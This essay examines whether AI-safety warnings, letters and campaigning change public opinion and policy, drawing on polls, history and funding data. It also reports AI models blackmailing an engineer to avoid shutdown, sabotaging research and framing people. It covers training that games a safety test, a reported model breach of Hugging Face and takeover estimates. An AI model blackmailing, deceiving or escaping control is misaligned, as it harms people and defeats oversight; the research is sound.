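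Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a fairly large effect would have been detectable. The experiment suggests that reading a few pages does not transform experts' views, but it cannot rule out a modest effect.

Field also found that people who knew less about safety research worried less. Among those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 41% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, in which case explaining the research might persuade some sceptics. But people who already worry may be more likely to read about safety. Most of the safety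 researchers in the sample had also been through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field, so they were well-read and worried before the survey began.

Field surveyed only experts, so the experiment cannot show whether newcomers would have changed their views more, as they did at Harvard. An hour in a lecture hall is also a much stronger intervention than five minutes of reading. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines are still the best evidence that warnings can raise concern among the general public, because they were large and randomised.

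### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Advocates mainly need to persuade people with power. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

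These are large changes for one year, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter were all released in that time. Hatz and colleagues cannot separate their effects, and they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT for the wider surge in regulation.

The survey data might still help, because the second survey ran in May and June 2023 and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May. If officials who answered in June were clearly more worried than those who answered in May, the statement would be a plausible cause. People who reply late to surveys may differ from those who reply early, but this comparison would be better than one across a whole year.

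### What the polls can show

About 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause in polling done after the pause letter and cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). But nobody had asked the same question before the letter, so the polls cannot show whether the letter changed any minds.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew ran the 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the spread of ChatGPT, the open letters of 2023, or both could explain the jump. Campaigning continued after 2023, so the three flat years are harder to explain if warnings steadily increase concern.

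Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose that year from 31% to nearly 40%, and was highest among people under 30, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Worry about jobs may explain this better than fear of extinction, since nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs.

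Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. The table draws on Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and an AP-NORC poll that Interfax reported.

| Date in 2026 | Pollster | "Too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Fox News (registered voters, about the use of AI) | 60% |
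| 17–23 February | Pew | 63% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% |

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast barely changed between February and late September, although in that time OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees signed Pacing the Frontier, and company heads called for a slowdown. The Pew and AP-NORC polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Still, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the warnings of that summer and autumn. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who see AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with 1,277 respondents a change of three points could easily be chance.

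The wording of a poll question affects measured support for slowing or pausing AI more than a month of news does. In September, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. Irtafax reports that when the firm Public First asked people in six countries to choose between pausing and continuing, between 45% and 51% chose a pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described the bill to likely voters and found 68% in favour. That included 63% of Republicans, while only 44% of Trump voters in Public First's poll wanted a pause.

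### What AI researchers want

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to research on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 39.2% wanted to slow the development of frontier systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that 54.9% favoured slowing or stopping development, but leaves out that "stopping" meant a temporary suspension.

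Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* points out that the survey also came soon after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Without an earlier survey of the same people, nobody can tell whether his resignation affected the answers.

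People who want slower AI development don't necessarily fear extinction. When Cybernews asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend. In a much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate. Existential threats were not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Researchers who support a slowdown may therefore want different things from it. These results don't contradict the demand for a slowdown, because someone can consider extinction a serious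 possibility and still name another worry first.

### Did the 2023 warnings cause the summits?

Roussel and colleagues write that expert warnings in 2023 "triggered rapid political action". They list President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the Bletchley Park summit in November, the British and American AI safety institutes, and the network of institutes that governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so those two are partly assessing their own organisation's success.

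Their evidence is that the political action came after the warnings. Several other causes fit the same dates.

| Rival cause | Why it fits | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Officials could try the technology themselves | Whether governments acted in the same way where the letters got little coverage |
| Policy work already under way | The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 | Dates on drafts and budget requests |
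| Private contact with companies | Rishi Sunak met three company heads two weeks before announcing the summit | Minutes and briefing notes |
| National ambition | Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI | Cabinet papers on why Britain should host |
| Imitation | The United States announced its institute during the British summit | Whether officials cited the British example or the warnings |

If other governments copied Britain, the institutes on the list are largely the result of one decision and should not be counted as separate evidence that warnings work.

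The content of the new rules is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing. American state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, 440% more than the year before, according to Hatz and colleagues. The few that became law mostly dealt with matters such as police use of AI, privacy and fake political advertisements. Warnings about extinction do not explain why legislators chose those subjects, but public access to ChatGPT might. At the Bletchley summit, however, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks from frontier models rather than one on jobs or copyright. ChatGPT explains why governments wanted to discuss AI, but not why they chose that subject. The warnings probably made a difference there, although private warnings may have mattered as much as the open letters.

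The history of the British institute supports this smaller claim. The government announced the taskforce that later became the institute in mid-March 2023, before the pause letter, and wanted it partly to help Britain build and use large models. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce then concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. The alarm of that spring may well have changed what the taskforce did, though the letters came too late to have caused its creation.

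Policy can also be undone, as when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues describe a steady build-up of institutions since 2023 but do not mention the revocation.

The same problem arose in 2026, when Pacing the Frontier came out a week after news of the Hugging Face breach. Sam Altman said the breach was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. This is some evidence that the breach moved him more than a petition did, though a chief executive also has reasons to appear responsive to events.

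Records made at the time would be more reliable than later recollections. An email in which an official changes a draft after reading a letter would be strong evidence that the letter had influence, while a draft that contained the policy before the letter came out would be strong evidence against it. Britain normally opens government papers after about 20 years, so most papers from 2023 will stay closed until the 2040s unless someone obtains them earlier.

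Advocates could learn sooner whether their work has an effect by running experiments. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random selection of New Mexico legislators the results of a poll of their own constituents, and reported in 2011 that those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. ControlAI could choose at random which British politicians to approach first, then compare what the two groups say in Parliament a year later. An open letter can't be tested this way because everyone can read it on the same day.

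### Two warnings about the bomb

A poor result soon after a warning may also be misleading. In June 1945, seven scientists on the American atomic bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a secret report to the Secretary of War. The Franck Report argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. The scientists predicted that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up with the United States.

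Within days of the report by Franck's group, a panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that no demonstration of the atomic bomb was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report. An assessment that August would have found that the report had drawn no public attention, changed no policy and reduced no risk.

Some of the Franck Report's effects came later, through the scientists who wrote it. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the seven, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, which published the report the following spring. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, as Franck's group had wanted, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Soviet Union's first bomb test in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, proved the scientists right about the arms race but does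 not show that they influenced it.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published in July 1955 and signed by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, asked governments to renounce war and scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. No government renounced war, but 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. The Pugwash conferences continued for decades, and their topics included how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

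The test ban treaty came eight years later, so it may also have had other causes. Fallout from an American nuclear test in 1954 had injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and frightened people in many countries, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to want an agreement. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, so the scientists' work on detecting such tests does not explain it directly. Matthew Evangelista nonetheless argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists did influence Soviet policy on testing. He drew on Soviet archives that historians could not see until about 30 years after the treaty.

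Campaigners on AI can fairly say that three years is too soon to judge the pause letter, but the same argument could be made for a letter that never had any effect. The argument is more convincing when campaigners can point to a channel through which a later effect might come, such as an organisation that the warning helped to create or a draft law that cites it. Pugwash was one such channel, and the bill in Congress that its sponsor calls a response to Pacing the Frontier might become another.

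### Why nobody has measured the risk

The test ban also shows how policy can change without much reducing the main danger. It reduced fallout, which was worth doing in itself, but testing continued underground, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled before peaking in 1986. Nobody can say how the treaty changed the chance of nuclear war, because no such war happened and there might not have been one without the treaty either.

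AI presents the same difficulty. Suppose advocates cut the risk of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of avoiding one over ten years would rise from 82% to 90%. That would be a great achievement, but ten years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome either way. There is only one world to observe, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether the advocates had succeeded.

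Roussel and colleagues offer a theory of how changed opinions could reduce the risk. In their model, two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Each compares the cost of losing control of it, *C*, with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a state will pause alongside its rival when

*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) / (2(1 − *s*)) − 1

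Here *s* is the chance that a state avoids a catastrophe if it races and wins, and *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology. With the paper's values of 0.85 and 0.1, each state will join a pause once it thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it puts that ratio above about 8.9. Between the two values, a joint pause and a race are both stable, so the obstacle to a pause is the states' lack of trust in each other. In this model, advocates could make an agreement possible by raising a government's estimate of the ratio from 1 to 2. Raising it from 3 to 6 would achieve nothing unless somebody also found a way to check that the rival had paused.

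The model explains a mechanism but does not measure anything. Its 15% risk of catastrophe comes from surveys of researchers, whose answers vary widely. In a group of respondents whose median answer was 5% in 2023, the average was 16.2%, because some gave very high numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of such questions also affects the answers. If the risk is 5% instead of 15%, the threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

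Evaluators can track things that ought to affect risk, such as how many models outsiders test before release or how quickly companies fix the problems testers find. These measures are useful, but some are hard to interpret. If incident reports increase under the new state laws, AI may have become more dangerous or companies may have become more honest. Expert opinion can't replace these measures. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and most thought AI governance was failing, but this was a judgment about policy and didn't measure danger.

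Advocacy could have increased the risk. People who warn that AI will be immensely powerful also tell investors and governments that it is worth having. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the founders of the leading AI companies had read many of the early warnings, and several cited the danger as a reason to build the technology first.

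## How political work differs from technical safety research

Neither technical researchers nor campaigners can say how much their work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend. But technical researchers can often find out within weeks whether a method changed a model, while campaigners may never learn whether a letter persuaded a minister.

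| | Technical safety research | Political work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this system behave as intended, and how can anyone tell? | Who should do what, and what would get them to do it? |
| Product | Training methods, tests, tools for inspecting models | Letters, draft laws, treaty texts, promises from companies |
| Test of success | The model behaves better in situations it was not trained on | Someone in power does what they would not otherwise have done |
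| Feedback | Days to months, and researchers can repeat the experiment | Months to decades, and each event happens once |
| Skills | Programming, statistics, design of experiments | Drafting, negotiation, law, getting on with strangers |
| Undoing a mistake | Usually easy before release, often impossible once a model or method has spread | Depends on who has come to rely on the decision |

Governance research falls between political work and technical safety research. Its subject is political, but it mostly produces papers, as technical research does. Unlike a technical researcher, though, someone who proposes a licence for AI companies can't test the idea in an experiment before a country adopts it.

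Repetition is also more useful in political work than in research. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, points out that novelty is the main value in research, whereas politicians are persuaded by hearing the same thing from several independent people (Segerie, 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*). A second adviser who gives a minister the same warning may therefore convince them, even without adding anything new.

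### What Anthropic trained and measured

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in invented dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then tried to train this behaviour out of its own model, Claude.

They think the cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When Claude had to act by itself, with tools such as email, it fell back on what it had absorbed from human writing, including science fiction about rogue AIs. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

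The main test combined three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. After the team trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios, the rate fell only to 15%. Training on examples that also included the AI's reasoning about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

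A set of examples with only a twenty-eighth as much text worked just as well, though it hardly resembled the test. In these examples, a person facing the dilemma asks Claude for advice, and Claude's answers follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. The team could also find out which steps mattered. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model gave in 19% of the time.

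Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of a separate automated audit. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

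Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others their benefit lasted through later training. But even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what it thinks itself, so the model had not fully adopted the character it was learning about.

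The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company was evaluating its own product. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say that a score of zero on their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### The same experiment on a letter

Kutasov's team could test a step in their recipe by removing it and training the model again, but nobody can rerun July 2026 to see what would have happened if Pacing the Frontier had said "stop" instead of "pace", or if the Hugging Face breach had not occurred. Anyone can still count the letter's signatures, work out what share of each company's staff signed, and find the bill whose sponsor calls it a response to the letter.

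Drafters could test part of this in advance by showing different versions of a letter to randomly chosen employees and counting how many would sign each one. This would measure how many signatures a stronger demand would lose, but not how the White House would respond.

Campaigners can also make a mistake much like training a model on its test data, by improving the numbers that are easiest to improve without getting closer to their goal. Opening a letter to the public raises the number of signatures but may not persuade any more officials. A think tank can likewise hold more meetings with politicians who already agree with it.

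### Which mistakes last

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 two months after Sonnet 4.5, so it could correct its narrow training quickly. Few legislatures revise a law that fast. But some technical work is impossible to take back. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice. RLHF made chatbots more helpful and better behaved, which made them easier to sell. If ChatGPT started a dangerous race, then safety research contributed to it, although commercial researchers might have found the method anyway.

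Political decisions vary in how long they last. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in a day, while a treaty can bind a country for decades. A rule tends to last when somebody benefits from it, whether or not it works. For example, an AI company that has already paid for its compliance department may defend a useless rule because new competitors would have to pay for one too.

### Why each needs the other

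If the auditors that Illinois will require, or the federal evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, rely on a published list of scenarios, a company can train its model on the list and pass. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to cheat. Anthropic was trying to fix a real fault when it trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its own test. A strict law may then produce good scores without making models much safer, so legislators have to let evaluators keep some tests secret and replace tests often, and technical researchers have to keep inventing new ones.

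Technical researchers need politics because a safety method protects nobody until developers use it. Segerie cites ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest of any company on risk management, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would have scored 59%. Segerie also complains that more than a year after Anthropic published its work on constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, nobody had produced a shared version that other developers could install. Small safety teams may each have to build their own.

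Buck Shlegeris, who heads the technical lab Redwood Research, thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would deal with much of the risk of misaligned AI, but that companies have little time or desire to adopt them. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. An earlier estimate for the agreement was 7%, so these numbers are clearly guesses. They still suggest a sensible division of labour, in which diplomats negotiate a slowdown and engineers use the extra time to reduce the remaining risk.

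### Tools for checking an agreement

Some technical researchers work on problems that exist only because of politics. For example, if two countries agree to limit the training of AI models, each will want to know whether the other is training models it hasn't declared.

Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to check developers' training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind model. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from randomly chosen chips matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

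Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips. If a share *f* of all the chips is used for forbidden work and inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one misused chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips are misused, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection, however many chips there are in total. The calculation covers only chips the inspectors know about, so the sales records matter as much as the snapshots.

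Engineers can design a verification system, but diplomats have to settle who inspects, what counts as a violation and how a company protects its secrets from a rival's inspectors. Some people think political will is going to rise without much help, and that verification will then be the main obstacle to an agreement. Segerie replies that political will is unlikely to rise quickly enough, and that basic verification methods are already good enough to begin with. The second claim is plausible for a limited agreement between governments that want it to work, but much less convincing for rivals who expect each other to hide a data centre.

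Technical organisations are moving into political work. The safety lab FAR.AI, which planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, announced a technical governance division in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Other safety work may need legal changes before companies will do it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways competing AI companies could cooperate. They could test each other's models, report accidents to each other, share computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025.

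Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from joint projects even if they would win, and proposes official guidance and legal protection for such projects. Joint testing is legally much safer than a joint pause, because companies that test each other's models still compete to sell them. The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026 has since given the companies an actual antitrust case to consider.

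### How many people do this work

In autumn 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022 (McAleese, 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*). He listed the organisations he could find and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at the full-time staff of each, based on its website, LinkedIn and its publications.

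"Non-technical" covers very different jobs. The organisations McAleese labels as advocacy have about 80 staff in total. Another 85 people work for government bodies in Brussels, London and Washington, and the remaining 325 or so mostly do research and policy analysis. The labels are rough. For example, he does not label Encode AI as advocacy, although it co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

McAleese's count is probably too low for the large companies. He gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, and *Teaching Claude Why* alone names 11 people. The count may be too high for some universities. He lists 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one of its researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. A reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since his previous count, and suggested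 the current total might be too low by half or more. McAleese answered that part of the increase came from a simpler method, which assumes every organisation has always been its present size.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, separated research from advocacy more carefully, though only for AI governance in the United States. In 2025 he went through staff pages and sorted people by job title, splitting managers' time between research and advocacy. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1. Green-Lowe did not publish his list, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people.

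### Where the money goes

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and recruiting people to the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

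The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers eleven funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. At least one figure is slightly too high. The bulletin lists $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for AI safety in 2025, while *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) lists about $29 million in AI grants and $34 million in grants for all causes.

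Neither Coefficient Giving's announcement nor the bulletin shows how much went to governance research or advocacy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* put governance funding at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a total for advocacy, which would be hard to compile because some political organisations can keep their donors private. Anthropic's $20 million gift to a pro-safety campaign group for the 2026 midterms was larger than the governance total for 2023.

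Tax deductions also give American donors a reason to prefer research charities to lobbying groups. Funders may now be paying more attention to politics. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe thinks there should be more advocates than researchers, rather than the reverse. In his view, governance researchers mostly help the people who take proposals to politicians, and there are too few of those people for more research to do much good. He compares the researchers to a surveyor who helps carpenters use land well. The surveyor is worth employing when a thousand carpenters are putting up houses, but should help build when there are only two.

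His best evidence comes from his own meetings, where he found gaps in knowledge that did not call for new research. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover people at AI companies. A few months later, he met a member of Congress who did not know that nobody can simply look inside a language model and see how it works.

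Segerie makes a similar case using evidence from Europe and the UN, and would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He cites a count showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. He also searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in only one.

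A reader showed that that search was too narrow by having an AI model read every submission. The model found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised concerns about losing control of AI. Segerie then checked again and found about nine that mentioned extinction or something close to it. The corrected figures still support his main point that few participants talk about the worst outcomes, though they are well above the original count of one.

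Segerie and Green-Lowe both ran organisations that would gain from a shift of money towards advocacy, and Segerie tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. Researchers have the opposite interest. The ratio proves little, because the right number of advocates depends on how much one more would achieve, which nobody has measured. Segerie's most promising example is from Canada, where one ControlAI employee persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

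Advocates everywhere can use the same technical finding, and nobody knows beforehand which finding will matter. Segerie says the best paper for convincing policymakers is a technical team's 2025 study in which AI models resorted to blackmail, and that he shows it in all his presentations. Another technical team has since trained the behaviour out of Claude, so an official may now reply that Anthropic has solved the problem. An advocate who has read *Teaching Claude Why* can answer that a model may pass the blackmail test and still misbehave elsewhere.

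One reader of Segerie's essay doubted that today's best practices would be enough even if every company adopted them. Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but argues that audits and incident reports would at least show when current methods begin to fail. This is a good answer on governance, where many proposals are ready to use, but it does not justify moving people out of technical research, and Green-Lowe does not ask for that.

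Automating safety research might strengthen the case for advocacy. Anthropic has had Claude train other models without human help to improve their scores on several public safety benchmarks. Segerie expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up agreement between people, which would leave politics as the slower part. But benchmark scores can improve without better behaviour elsewhere, so people will still have to check what automated researchers produce.

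### Waiting for a disaster

Aviation and nuclear power got much of their regulation after accidents, so some people would wait for events to persuade others that AI needs regulation too. Segerie doubts that this will work. Safety researchers once expected that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be enough to stop development. When Anthropic published such a case in 2024, experts argued about whether it counted, and development continued.

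The Hugging Face breach came soon after Segerie's essay and provided a test. This time politicians responded with bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act. None has passed, but the response suggests that an incident can move politicians faster than years of meetings. The breach followed a decade of warnings about AI escaping control, though, so we can't tell from it how politicians would have reacted without those warnings.

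### Could campaigning make things worse?

In September 2025, some advocates wanted to build a popular movement to pressure politicians. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warned that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". One difficulty, described in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, is that Hollywood writers on strike over AI, people protesting against a local data centre and researchers who write about the singularity share few aims. The data centre restrictions that voters approved in the 2026 midterms gave this worry some support, because they do little to keep a model under control.

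A theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explains how a movement could backfire. Specialists usually handle an issue quietly and change policy in small steps. A crisis or campaign can bring the issue into national party politics, where change may be sudden and large but may also go in the wrong direction. If one party adopts AI safety as its own issue, the other may start to oppose it.

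Congress had not polarised over AI risk by mid-2026. Segerie reports that 39 members, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. He answers the fear of polarisation by arguing that AI policy is already partisan, but this nearly even split is a better answer. President Trump could still turn many Republicans against regulation, but he could do so whether or not anyone builds a movement.

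Researchers also worry that political work will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. The scientist was about as credible when urging action on climate change as when only reporting a finding, and lost credibility only when recommending more nuclear power stations. Endorsing a candidate is riskier. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, Floyd Zhang reported in 2023 that Trump supporters who were shown the endorsement trusted the journal less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines.

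These experiments support the advice in *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, although they were not about AI. The essay recommends campaigning on the policies that AI safety requires and keeping quiet about everything else. It treats credibility as shared across the field, so one researcher's opinions on immigration could prevent another from getting a meeting.

Segerie admits that international institutions are less open to pure advocacy groups, and says that his own organisation, CeSIA, gets into some meetings because it looks technical. He wants some groups to work inside institutions and others to pressure them from outside. He also describes a case in which he thinks groups were too cautious. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would stop reading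 if the submission named a risk the officials did not believe in, so they named none. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has a different objection. According to Segerie, he takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules. Segerie answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is much more dangerous. This argument will only convince readers who accept that estimate. A bad rule could also make a takeover more likely, for instance by driving research into secrecy.

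Green-Lowe's reply does not depend on the estimate. He argues that a rule that becomes outdated in a few years will have protected people until then, and his group's model bill would have created an office to keep its technical thresholds current. Legislators could also give a law an expiry date, which would force them to review it with newer evidence. An expiry date suits a duty to report incidents better than a limit on training, because a company could wait for the limit to expire.
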